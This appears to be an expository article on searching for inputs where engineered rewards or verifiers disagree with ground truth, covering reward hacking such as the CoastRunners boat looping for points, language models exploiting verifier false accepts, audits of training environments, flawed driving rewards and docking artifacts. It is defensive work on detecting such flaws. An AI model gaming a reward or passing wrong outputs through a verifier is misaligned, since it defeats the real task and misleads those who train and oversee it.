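# Adversarial search for inputs where an engineered reward disagrees with ground truth

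## Engineered rewards, ground truth and the search for disagreement

An engineered reward is a score, rule or test suite that someone writes by hand to stand in for what they want an automated system to achieve. Examples include the points total in a racing game, a formula that rates a driving manoeuvre, and a set of tests for a computer program. The reward rarely matches the real objective everywhere, so some inputs get high scores they do not deserve. Adversarial search means deliberately looking for those inputs, and checking each against a slower, more trustworthy judgement, before anyone trains a system on the reward.

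The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries things, receives a number for each attempt and shifts its behaviour toward whatever scored higher. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), gives the standard vocabulary. A policy is the rule by which the system picks an action in each situation, and a trajectory is the resulting sequence of situations and actions. The reward function assigns a number to every step, and the return is the sum of those numbers over the trajectory. The aim of training is to find a policy with a high expected return. The set-up is often simpler with language models. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make successful strategies more likely, as Barber and Denain explain in a survey of the industry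 for the research group Epoch AI.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case of a reward going wrong. An agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

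The game counted the targets correctly, and the learning algorithm raised the count, as OpenAI had built it to do. The error was the assumption that a higher count meant doing better in the race.

### Why people write rewards by hand

Designers use engineered rewards partly because the real objective can take too long to measure. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a robot that cleans offices. Its designer cares about how happy the user would be after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can spend those hours on every attempt in training. So the designer substitutes something quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

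Another reason is that success can be too rare to learn from. A robot arm that receives a point only when it completes its task may never complete it by accident, in which case every attempt scores zero and gives it nothing to learn from. Designers respond with reward shaping, which adds hints such as a little credit for moving toward the object and a little more for touching it. Driving has the same difficulty, since much of the value of a trip becomes clear only at its end. Of the 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 used rewards with hints of this kind, such as credit for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. It is easy to construct a scene in which either hint discourages good driving.

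DeepMind (2020) also treats the targets in the boat race as hints along the route that changed which strategy was best. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that hints leave the set of optimal policies unchanged if they add a reward of γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s'. Here Φ(s), the potential of state s, is any number that measures how promising the state is, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. When γ = 1, the added rewards along a path sum to the final potential minus the initial one, so a boat that circles back to where it started gains nothing from them, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave a reward on every lap.

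Most designers work by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which designers propose a reward, train a policy on it, look at the behaviour, revise the reward and start again. Language models now do much of the drafting, typically writing short Python functions that add up several weighted terms.

### Why training finds what the reward overrates

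Amodei and colleagues use a cleaning robot to illustrate Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. In their example, a designer notices that the robot's success rises with the amount of bleach it uses, and so rewards bleach use. The correlation is real under ordinary conditions, but a robot trained to maximise bleach use can pour bleach down the drain without cleaning anything.

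The mechanism requires no intent from the system. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats optimisation as a search that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends to move toward those with higher reward. Behaviours that the reward underrates lose out in such a search, and the designer forgoes whatever good they would have done. But if the search comes near a behaviour that the reward overrates, each further step of training tends to make that behaviour more common.

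### Notation and three things to search for

A configuration x is whatever the reward scores: a single state, a whole trajectory, a molecule, a program or an answer to a question. The engineered reward R'(x) takes almost no computation and is meant to predict the ground truth R(x), which comes from an evaluator that takes much more time or labor, such as a laboratory assay, an exact solver or a careful human inspection. A disagreement is a configuration, or a pair of them, on which R' and R conflict. Disagreements occur well outside games. Some published driving rewards score a crash above a safer outcome, and molecular docking programs, which estimate how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, give top scores to some molecules that fail to bind in the laboratory.

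An attacker, meaning the procedure or model that does the looking, can aim at a high score on a bad configuration:

> maximise R'(x) over all x with R(x) ≤ t

Here t is a threshold below which the designer counts the result as a failure. Many engineered rewards are verifiers, programs that only pass or fail a model's output. For verifiers, the target reduces to a simple condition. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, writes A(c) = 1 when the verifier accepts an output c and T(c) = 1 when the output is truly correct, and searches for false accepts, which are outputs with A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0.

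When both quantities are graded, the attacker can look for the largest gap instead:

> maximise R'(x) − R(x)

Searching for the largest gap between the engineered reward and the ground truth needs no threshold, but the two quantities must share a scale, and often they do not. Subtracting a yes-or-no assay result from a docking score in units of energy, for example, does not give a meaningful number. The largest gap may also occur at a configuration that training would never lead to. If both scales run from 0 to 1, a configuration with a score of 0.6 and a true value of 0 has a gap of 0.6, while one with a score of 1.0 and a true value of 0.5 has a gap of 0.5. An optimiser that can reach both will settle on the second because its score is higher, even though its gap is smaller.

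Comparing pairs removes the need for a common scale. A misranking is a pair x, y such that

> R'(x) > R'(y) and R(x) < R(y)

Skalse and colleagues formally define a hackable pair of rewards by this condition, stated over policies and their expected returns. They illustrate it with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the engineered reward counts only the attic, it produces a misranking, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner values those outcomes at 1 and 2. If the reward omits only the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces a misranking. An incomplete reward can therefore be harmless, but it is hard to tell which omissions matter without checking.

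How informative a misranking is depends on which policies the search can compare. Skalse and colleagues also proved that when the comparison includes every randomised policy, the two rewards always rank some pair in opposite orders, unless one reward is constant or both order all policies identically. A disagreement is therefore almost certain to exist in that setting, and a designer needs to know where the disagreements lie, how bad they are and whether an optimiser would run into them.

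In the boat race, all three searches could find the lagoon circuit. It earns a very high score without finishing the race, its score is far from the ground truth on any sensible common scale, and it scores higher than a normal run to the finish line.

### Testing a reward and testing a trained policy

OpenAI learned about the lagoon by training an agent and watching it. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. Their objections to it concerned rewards learned from data, but they apply equally to rewards that people write. Training is expensive. A bad result is ambiguous, because the reward may be at fault or the training may have failed to optimise it. A good result covers only the environment in which the policy ran. For example, suppose the user prefers A to B to C, while the reward ranks A above C above B. The trained policy goes to A and looks perfect. If the way to A is blocked,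 a policy that optimises the same reward goes to C, the worst of the three.

A hand-written reward offers a more direct route because it is ordinary software. Anyone with the code can read it and notice a missing term, or run it on millions of configurations, including ones that no current policy would produce. Ray's attacker only needs to query the verifier repeatedly, without seeing the source code, and his experiments ran in plain Python without a graphics processor. A reward model, a neural network trained to imitate human judgements, also accepts unlimited queries, but a designer can learn very little from reading its weights about what it will overrate.

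*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives a small example from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, each with a supplied reward. Of 67 policies trained for its walking and crawling tasks, 9 earned more than 75 percent of the available reward. The only two raters, both from the project itself, judged the movement of all 9 unnatural. Reinforcement learning is known for odd gaits, so the learning algorithm might have caused the strange movement. To rule that out, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backward and the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable reward, which showed that the loophole was in the reward.

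Cost is another reason to search for faulty tasks. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing per task when it trains a language model, and a faulty task can waste that money. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, spent $14.36 on model calls to attack 49 coding tasks three times each and check the results.

Rewards can also be compared without an adversarial search. Gleave and colleagues remove any potential-based shaping from two rewards, compute the correlation ρ between what remains over a chosen sample of transitions, and report the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones. They proved that a small distance limits how badly a policy optimised for one reward can do on the other. But the correlation is an average, so a small region that one reward overrates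 hardly changes it. The guarantee therefore weakens when the sample gives little weight to the places that an optimal policy visits. An adversarial search looks specifically for these overrated regions.

Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a reward-checking agent could search for scenarios that a learning system rated highly but a human would label as poor. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) applied a related idea to simulated driving. In the paper's account, a designer usually tunes a reward on some representative road scenes, revises it after finding a scene where it produces bad driving, and repeats the process, sometimes until after the car is on the road. The proposed method generates new scenes during development, choosing those where the designer's answer would reveal most about the intended reward. These tended to be edge cases for the current reward. The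 method falls between the two kinds of test, since a planner must find the best trajectory under the reward in each scene, but no policy has to be trained.

Developers of language models now audit training environments both before and during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Xiaomi model, describes a "hack agent" that probed environments before training and found many exploits that the developers had not seen in training. It ran again after each round of repairs until it found none. The team kept auditing during training because a changing policy may discover shortcuts that the search missed, and this caution seems right. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also describes an audit before a large training run. The team still merged 305 fixes across 114 of the environments during the run, which shows how much can remain after a first inspection. Some of those fixes dealt with broken tasks rather than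 exploitable rewards, so the figure overstates what a better search could have caught.

### The four parts of a search

Every search of this kind has four parts. The space of configurations defines what the attacker may submit, such as any legal sequence of steering commands or any change to a program's source code. The search method picks which configurations to try, for instance by random mutation (fuzzing), numerical optimisation or prompting a language model for ideas. The evaluator supplies R(x) for the candidates worth checking, which determines which of them are real disagreements. The coverage claim states how much of the space, the code or the known types of flaw the search reached. Without it, a report of "nothing found" could mean either that the reward is sound or that the search was too limited. Ray states that his fuzzers use fixed templates and a single mutation loop, so they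 cover the types of bug he chose to target and do not represent everything a trained language model might produce.

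## What counts as a disagreement

A verifier disagrees with ground truth when it passes a wrong output (a false accept) or fails a right one (a false reject). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with imperfect verifiers, defines the false-accept rate as the share of incorrect responses that the verifier rewards, and the false-reject rate as the share of correct responses that it rejects. Both rates depend on which responses were tested, so a verifier can have no false accepts on a thousand sample answers and still pass one simple trick every time, if the sample didn't include that trick.

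Training teaches the model to exploit false accepts, because a wrong output that passes gets the same reinforcement as a right one. A false reject wastes a good attempt but gives the model no undeserved reward.

A mistake also has to be regular for a model to learn it. *Checking the Checkers* separates random errors, which affect correct or incorrect responses by chance, from systematic errors, which follow from some feature of the response, such as its layout or a particular word. A model can learn to produce the feature that triggers a systematic error. The false accepts of real test suites are systematic, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests on every attempt, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out. In that paper's own training run, however, the share of rewarded wrong programs stayed flat, so a persistent error does not guarantee exploitation. Reinforcement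 learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model against a verifier, and Moya, Thornley and Lin showed in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) that the feedback the model receives is in general not enough to detect the wrong outputs the verifier accepts, so designers need ground truth from outside the training process.

A misranking is a disagreement about order. With a pass-or-fail verifier, two single outputs are misranked only if one is a false accept and the other a false reject. A verifier that never fails a right answer can therefore have thousands of false accepts and no misranked pair of outputs, but it can still misrank policies. Suppose one policy answers correctly 90 percent of the time and gives wrong answers that fail the other 10 percent, while another always gives the same wrong answer, which passes. The verifier gives them average rewards of 0.9 and 1, but their true averages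 are 0.9 and 0. Training on the verifier's reward therefore favors moving from the first policy to the second.

Skalse and colleagues warn that simple behaviours with high true value and low engineered reward may appear early in training and lead a designer to trust the reward. True performance then falls as optimisation continues.

The size of a misranking is easiest to state as the true value lost by choosing the wrong member of the pair, R(y) − R(x), which is 0.9 in the example above. This quantity uses only the scale of the ground truth, whereas the gap R'(x) − R(x) also depends on R'(x), which can change a great deal without changing which behaviour the reward favours.

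### Why raw differences in score mislead

Gleave and colleagues count two rewards R₁ and R₂ as equivalent when

> R₂(s, a, s') = λR₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for some positive number λ and some bounded potential Φ. Here a is the action that takes the system from state s to state s'. Multiplying by λ changes the units, like switching from dollars to cents. The other two terms are the potential-based shaping from the previous section. Over an endless trajectory with γ below 1 they add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Equivalent rewards therefore have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount.

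Suppose three car trips from the same starting point have returns of 100 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. Multiplying the reward by 10 changes the returns to 1,000, 0 and −500. Adding shaping with a potential of −1,000 at the start and zero once the trip is over then changes them to 2,000, 1,000 and 500, ignoring discounting. The crash's return has gone from −50 to 500, and a search for the largest R' − R would score it as a much worse error than before, even though the order of the trips and the relative distances between their returns are unchanged.

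Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of trajectories only when they share a distribution of starting states. If one drive begins where the potential is −1,000 and another where it is zero, shaping adds 1,000 to the first and nothing to the second. Shaping alone may then make the pair look misranked.

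Adding a constant to every step's reward can also change which policy is best. Knox explains in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that such a shift is safe if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, which is not true of tasks that end at a goal. For example, if a robot in a grid receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal, its best policy is to take the shortest route. Adding 2 to every step's reward gives the robot +1 for each step it spends away from the goal, so its best policy is never to reach it.

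Two rewards can share an optimal policy in one environment without being equivalent. Gleave and colleagues built two grid rewards, Path and Cliff, that share an optimal policy when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips sideways, the optimal policy under Cliff takes a longer route to avoid the penalty for falling.

### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Harmless changes of scale don't alter how a reward ranks outcomes, so a designer can test the reward by checking which of two outcomes it scores higher. Knox and colleagues did this for autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 papers and studied 10 of them closely, writing to the papers' authors for missing details. They applied eight sanity checks. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, and one that fails any of the last four may be faulty.

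| Check | What to look for | Finding in the driving papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | Hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers gave hints; of the 8 studied closely, none discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | A clearly worse trip with a higher return | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | Acceptance of more danger than people accept | 9 of 9 rewards |
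| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in trained policies that the reward encourages | Nothing catastrophic; one racing car hugged the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter and have no term in the reward | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count; an example is a collision penalty alongside repair costs |
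| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until a particular algorithm behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount, time step or ending conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

To check preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They presumed that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards (in the tenth task a collision appeared to be impossible), and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed a higher return.

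| Reward | Parked | Crash halfway | Completed trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Navigating a roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a motion planner | −3,711.2 | 174.8 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection with a clear view | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA reward gave 1 point per metre of progress and deducted at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On the roundabout, a crash lost the car 10 points, which it could regain in about two tenths of a second at the speed with the highest reward. The motion-planner reward failed instead because it penalised a parked car for every second below the target speed until time ran out, a total of more than 3,700 points. Raising its crash penalty from 50 to 500 would still have left the parked car with a lower score than one that crashed.

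These figures are estimates. Where a paper gave no route length, Knox and colleagues usually assumed 1 km, and they left out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training. One of the seven rewards that favoured the crash came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. But most of the margins are hundreds of points wide, so different assumptions about route length or speed would probably not reverse them.

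The same comparison can help confirm a suspected loophole. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory that contains bad behaviour, editing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and computing the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the bad behaviour.

### Indifference points

The intersection reward in the last row and one other reward, for driving through crowds, put the crash below the parked car. That is a low bar, since a crash return of −1.01 would also have passed at the intersection. To find out how much danger a reward tolerates, Knox and colleagues borrowed a device from utility theory. Let A be a bad outcome, B a safe default and C a good outcome, with returns G(A) < G(B) < G(C). There is some probability p for which

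> G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

At this indifference point, the reward gives the same value to the safe default as to a gamble that ends well with probability p. For driving, A is the crash halfway, B is staying parked and C is a completed trip. Rearranging the formula gives the number of completed trips per crash:

> p/(1 − p) = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(B))

The right-hand side is a ratio of differences, so it stays the same if all three returns are multiplied by a positive number or increased by the same amount. Each crash also involves half a trip of driving, so the distance per crash at the indifference point is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of a trip.

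With the earlier returns of 100 for success, 0 for idling and −50 for a crash, driving has the same expected return as idling when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 1/3. For a 10 km trip, this means the car completes 5 km of successful trips per crash, and the half trip that ends in the crash adds another 5 km. Under this reward, a car that crashes once every 10 km is therefore as good as one that stays parked, and a car that crashes once every 11 km is better.

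Suppose the designer wants no more than one crash per 100,000 km. That is 10,000 trip lengths, which requires 9,999.5 completed trips per crash and a crash return of −100 × 9,999.5 = −999,950. Few people who set a penalty by intuition would choose a number that large. A penalty of 50 is too small by a factor of about 20,000, even though it looks reasonable next to a bonus of 100.

The intersection reward had an indifference point of p = 0.83, or about five safe crossings for each crash. With a crossing only 20 m long, this comes to one crash every 0.11 km. The reward for driving through crowds was the strictest of the nine, at one crash every 1.02 km. The other seven have no such limit, because even a certain crash scores higher than staying parked. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported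 crashes by 37 to account for the alcohol. Under the crowd-driving reward, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drivers would score as well as one that stayed parked. The comparison is loose, since police reports miss many minor collisions and a simulator counts all of them, but underreporting could hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

A practical objection to large penalties is that a beginner's policy crashes often, so a learning algorithm that faces a realistic penalty may correctly learn not to drive, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or gradually raise the weight on crashes to its true value. In their view, the true reward is part of the task and should not depend on how well the learner currently drives. That seems right for testing, because someone still has to check the reward that applies at the end,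 even if a more lenient one may help during training.

The check should also cover how the training code changes the reward. Knox gives the example of a reward with −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination, and warns about clipping. If the code clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, the collision penalty shrinks to the same size as the reward for arriving. If idling scores 0 and trips are 10 km long, the highest crash rate at which driving scores at least as well as idling rises from one per 10 million km to one per 15 km.

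### How a high average hides a terrible configuration

Indifference points and misranked pairs expose particular failures. A second family of measures summarises agreement over many configurations. It includes the correlation-based distance of Gleave and colleagues, whose name is EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. To remove any shaping, EPIC converts each reward to a standard form:

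> C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

Here S, A and S' are a state, an action and a next state picked independently at random, and E is the average over them. If shaping raises the potential of s', the first term rises by γ times the increase and the second falls by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The correlation then ignores differences of scale, so the comparison avoids the problem of misleading raw differences.

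Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show how much the result still depends on the sample of transitions. In their maze, an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. In a sample from an agent moving at random, the distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a sample from an expert, it was 0.00005, the same as the measured distance between the true reward and itself. But policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of about −30, compared with −5 for policies trained on the true reward.

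A reward learned by regression was 0.036 from the true reward in the random sample, twice as far as Mirage, yet policies trained on it did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. Anyone who chose the reward with the smaller average distance would have picked Mirage, the disastrous one. A sample that mixed random and expert behaviour did reveal the problem with Mirage, at a distance of 0.397, because the mixture got around the wall and then strayed from the goal. But a designer who did not already know about the distant spot would have had no particular reason to trust that sample over the others.

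The theorem that accompanies EPIC makes this dependence explicit. The true return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most

> 16K‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward, and K is the largest factor by which an optimal policy for either reward visits some transition more often than the sample does. If a policy settles in a place that makes up a millionth of the sample, K is about a million. With D = 0.017 and γ = 0.99, the bound permits a loss of roughly 27 million times ‖R‖₂, which is no protection.

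Muslimani and colleagues take an average over human preferences instead. A person compares pairs of trajectories, or of gambles between trajectories, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how often the reward puts them in the same order:

> (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, and Q is the number they order oppositely. X₀ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. In the driving example, success earns 10, idling 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above idling, while most people would not. The reward orders the other five of the six possible pairs correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

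A coefficient of 0.67 is visibly imperfect, but the same error can leave it much closer to 1. If the person ranks 12 options, which makes 66 pairs, and the reward gets only this one pair wrong, the coefficient is 64/66, or 0.97, even though the reward still ranks a one-in-ten chance of crashing above not driving. Adding more easy comparisons pushes the coefficient closer to 1 without making the reward any safer.

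Such measures are instead useful for choosing between rewards. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for a small grid game. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better policies 65 percent of the time without the coefficient and 93 percent with it. The researchers ranked trajectories by the game's own performance measure instead of asking an expert, so the preferences were less noisy than most people's would be. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the coefficient to screen rewards for a racing game and found that it predicted success reliably only when the set of preferences was large enough. The paper's main experiments collected 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds, which was probably too few for the coefficient to help much.

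Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers picture some ordinary range of behaviour and choose a reward that tracks the objective within it. In a traffic simulator, for instance, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. The paper defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in this way under a base policy, and reward hacking as what happens when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. In four realistic settings, including traffic control and blood glucose regulation, the correlation was present under the base policy and broke down under optimisation. On this account, a reward that later fails should be expected to agree well with the objective on average over ordinary behaviour, so such agreement is hardly evidence against hacking.

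### When a search finds nothing

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if it misranks no pair of policies. Their theorem about randomised policies, introduced in the previous section, also holds for any smaller set that contains an open region, meaning a policy and every policy that differs from it only by small changes in action probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must order the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rates all the policies equally.

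The cleaning robot from the previous section shows why small adjustments matter. A reward that counts the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen produced no misranking when the robot either always or never cleaned a given room, but it does produce one when the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else has an engineered return of 1 and a true return of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten has a lower engineered return, 0.9, but a higher true return, 1.9.

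The general argument is geometric. A policy's visit counts are the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward, so each reward function points in a direction, and moving the counts that way raises the return. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, and an open region leaves room to take that step.

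Considering only good policies does not avoid the problem. Skalse and colleagues showed that the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best engineered return, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies. For a finite list of policies, however, every true reward has some proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it and still never misranks a pair on the list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a small missing condition, that the visit counts of the listed policies must not all lie on one line.

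Unless the engineered reward is constant or orders every policy correctly, some disagreements exist among randomised policies. If a search over these policies finds none, the disagreements were out of its reach or too small for it to report. With a finite list, such as a fixed set of deterministic controllers, a search can compare every pair and establish that the list contains no misranking. This result does not apply to controllers outside the list.

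The theorem does not show how large a misranking is or how likely training is to encounter it, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and Laidlaw and colleagues reject it as too restrictive for real proxies. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, ignoring pairs whose true values differ by less than some amount ε. Researchers who adopt this rule in a search can make a more useful claim, that they compared a given set of policies and found no misranked pair whose true values differed by more than ε.

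A reward with no misrankings may still be poor, because the definition permits ties. A constant reward, for example, is unhackable but gives an agent nothing to learn from. Knox and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which the reward is the fraction of the route completed. A taxi service that always stops halfway gets the same expected return as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. The researchers would much rather use the second service, but a search for misrankings alone would miss this pair.

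## Why rare errors rise to the top of a ranking

An error that affects one configuration in 100,000 barely changes a reward's average accuracy, and a random test of 1,000 configurations will miss it about 99 times in 100. An optimiser is much more likely to find such an error, because it keeps the configurations with the highest scores, and a badly overrated configuration tends to be among them. The clearest measurements of this effect come from drug discovery, where researchers rank billions of molecules by a hand-built score and test a few of the highest-ranked in the laboratory.

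### Ranking molecules by docking

Many drugs work by binding to a pocket in a protein. A molecular docking program starts from the protein's three-dimensional structure, places a candidate molecule in the pocket in many positions and shapes, and estimates how well it fits. DOCK, the program used for most of the results below, adds up the electrical attraction between molecule and protein, the short-range forces between neighbouring atoms, and the energy needed to remove the water around the molecule.

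In the earlier notation, the configuration x is a molecule, R'(x) is its docking score (with the sign flipped, because docking programs assign lower energies to better fits), and R(x) is how strongly it binds in a laboratory test. The score is a rough guide to binding strength. *Open-Source Molecular Docking and AI-Augmented Structure-Based Drug Design*, a review of the field, warns that small score differences between related molecules often mean nothing, and that docking is better at picking candidates than at predicting how tightly they bind.

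Docking 1.3 billion molecules against one protein took about 740,000 hours of computing, or roughly two seconds per molecule. A laboratory test costs far more, because a supplier usually has to synthesise the molecule first, so research teams tend to test dozens or hundreds. The pool of candidates grew from about 3.5 million readily available molecules in 2016 to 29 billion that suppliers offered to make on demand by 2023. Picking the best 100 of N molecules is a form of optimisation, even though nobody trains a policy, and it becomes more intense as N grows.

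### What a larger library brings to the top

In 2023, three docking researchers measured how library growth affects the ranking. They docked 344 million molecules against the dopamine D4 receptor, about 1.3 billion against the sigma-2 receptor and about 1.6 billion against the serotonin 5-HT2A receptor. From each set they drew random subsets, starting at 100,000 molecules and rising to a billion where the set was large enough, and repeated the draw 30 times at each size. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the library size, so each tenfold increase gave a similar gain, with no sign of levelling off.

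The best-scoring molecule in each subset departed from this pattern. Its score improved faster than the others' as the library grew. When the researchers inspected the top-ranked molecules, they found scoring errors instead of exceptional fits. For the D4 receptor, the top molecules were often bent into strained shapes, and the program had not accounted for the energy needed to bend them. For sigma-2, the program gave some molecules too small a penalty for losing their surrounding water. For sigma-2 and 5-HT2A, some molecules had the wrong charges on their atoms or were in the wrong tautomer (a form of the same molecule with a hydrogen atom in a different place).

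In a docking screen of 1.3 billion molecules against sigma-2, more than 98 percent of the top 100 were incorrect tautomers. Such artifacts almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000, so the ones that reached the top made up at most about 0.008 percent of the library.

A wrong tautomer is arguably a mistake in preparing the input, since the program may have accurately scored the form it received. The score still disagrees with ground truth in practice, because it applies to a form the molecule does not normally take. The researchers identified these artifacts by inspecting their chemistry and did not report laboratory tests of the top 100. A few of those molecules might bind anyway, but their scores are not evidence that they do.

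Screening teams test their scoring before a large run. For 5-HT2A, the researchers checked that the program ranked 47 known binders above 2,050 decoys, molecules with similar physical properties that probably do not bind. If artifacts occur once in 100,000 molecules, a set that size would contain 0.02 on average. Another control used about 1.16 million molecules, which would include about 12 artifacts at the same rate. But it tested whether the known binders still ranked near the top, and 12 artifacts would hardly have changed the result.

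### A fixed number of tests

To illustrate the problem, the researchers supposed that 0.001 percent of molecules are artifacts, that all of them outrank every sound molecule, and that the laboratory can test 100 molecules.

| Molecules docked | Artifacts in the library | Artifacts among the 100 tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 10 | 10 |
| 10 million | 100 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100 |

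The researchers worked out the first and last rows, and the middle row follows from the same assumptions. The score has the same error rate in all three. If a fraction f of N molecules are artifacts and the laboratory tests k, artifacts fill every place once fN reaches k. To keep them to 10 of the 100 places in a billion-molecule library, the developers would have to cut the error rate to one in 100 million. Alternatively, the laboratory could keep artifacts to the same 10% share by testing 100,000 molecules.

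As a library grows, a fixed number of tests covers a smaller fraction of it. The top 100 molecules are the best 1 in 10,000 in a library of a million, but the best 1 in 10 million in a library of a billion. If both libraries contain the same mix of molecules, the best 1 in 10,000 should include the same proportion of artifacts in each. The larger library also contains more good molecules, but a team that tests only the top 100 never reaches them.

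Some real artifacts score lower than some sound molecules, so the researchers also ran a simulation. They drew scores for sound molecules from a normal distribution and scores for artifacts from either an extreme-value or a uniform distribution. They then varied the artifact rate and the library size, repeating each setting 20 times. With both artifact distributions, artifacts came to dominate the top of the list as the library grew.

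### Picking from lower ranks

They proposed spreading the tests over a wider range of ranks instead of testing only the top 100. A team would pick 20 molecules from each of five bands: ranks 1 to 100, 101 to 1,000, 1,001 to 10,000, 10,001 to 100,000, and 100,001 to 1,000,000. In the simulation, this cut the share of artifacts among the picks in larger libraries from 100 percent to between 25 and 50 percent. The result depends on how many artifacts there are and how high they score. In the last row of the table, for example, 10,000 artifacts would fill the first three bands, so 60 of the 100 picks would still be artifacts.

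The strategy works because the team loses little by going down the list. In earlier laboratory tests on the D4 and sigma-2 receptors, the hit rate (the share of tested molecules that bind) rose with the docking score and then leveled off. In a billion-molecule screen, the top million may have almost equal chances of binding. Teams can also rescore the top molecules with a second program that has different flaws.

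A designer looking for disagreements should start at the very top of the ranking. In the sigma-2 screen, nearly every molecule in the top 100 was an artifact, whereas finding one of those top-ranked artifacts by random sampling would have taken at least 13,000 molecules on average. Sorting a large set of configurations by R' and inspecting the first hundred is therefore a crude but effective adversarial search. Its findings may not carry over to other applications of the score, because the flaws at the top differed between receptors.

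### Does the pattern hold at 13 billion molecules?

Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) ran a larger screen in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, searching a library of 13.2 billion molecules for inhibitors of AmpC β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme. ChemSTEP saves computing time by docking a random sample and then repeatedly docking molecules that resemble the best ones found so far.

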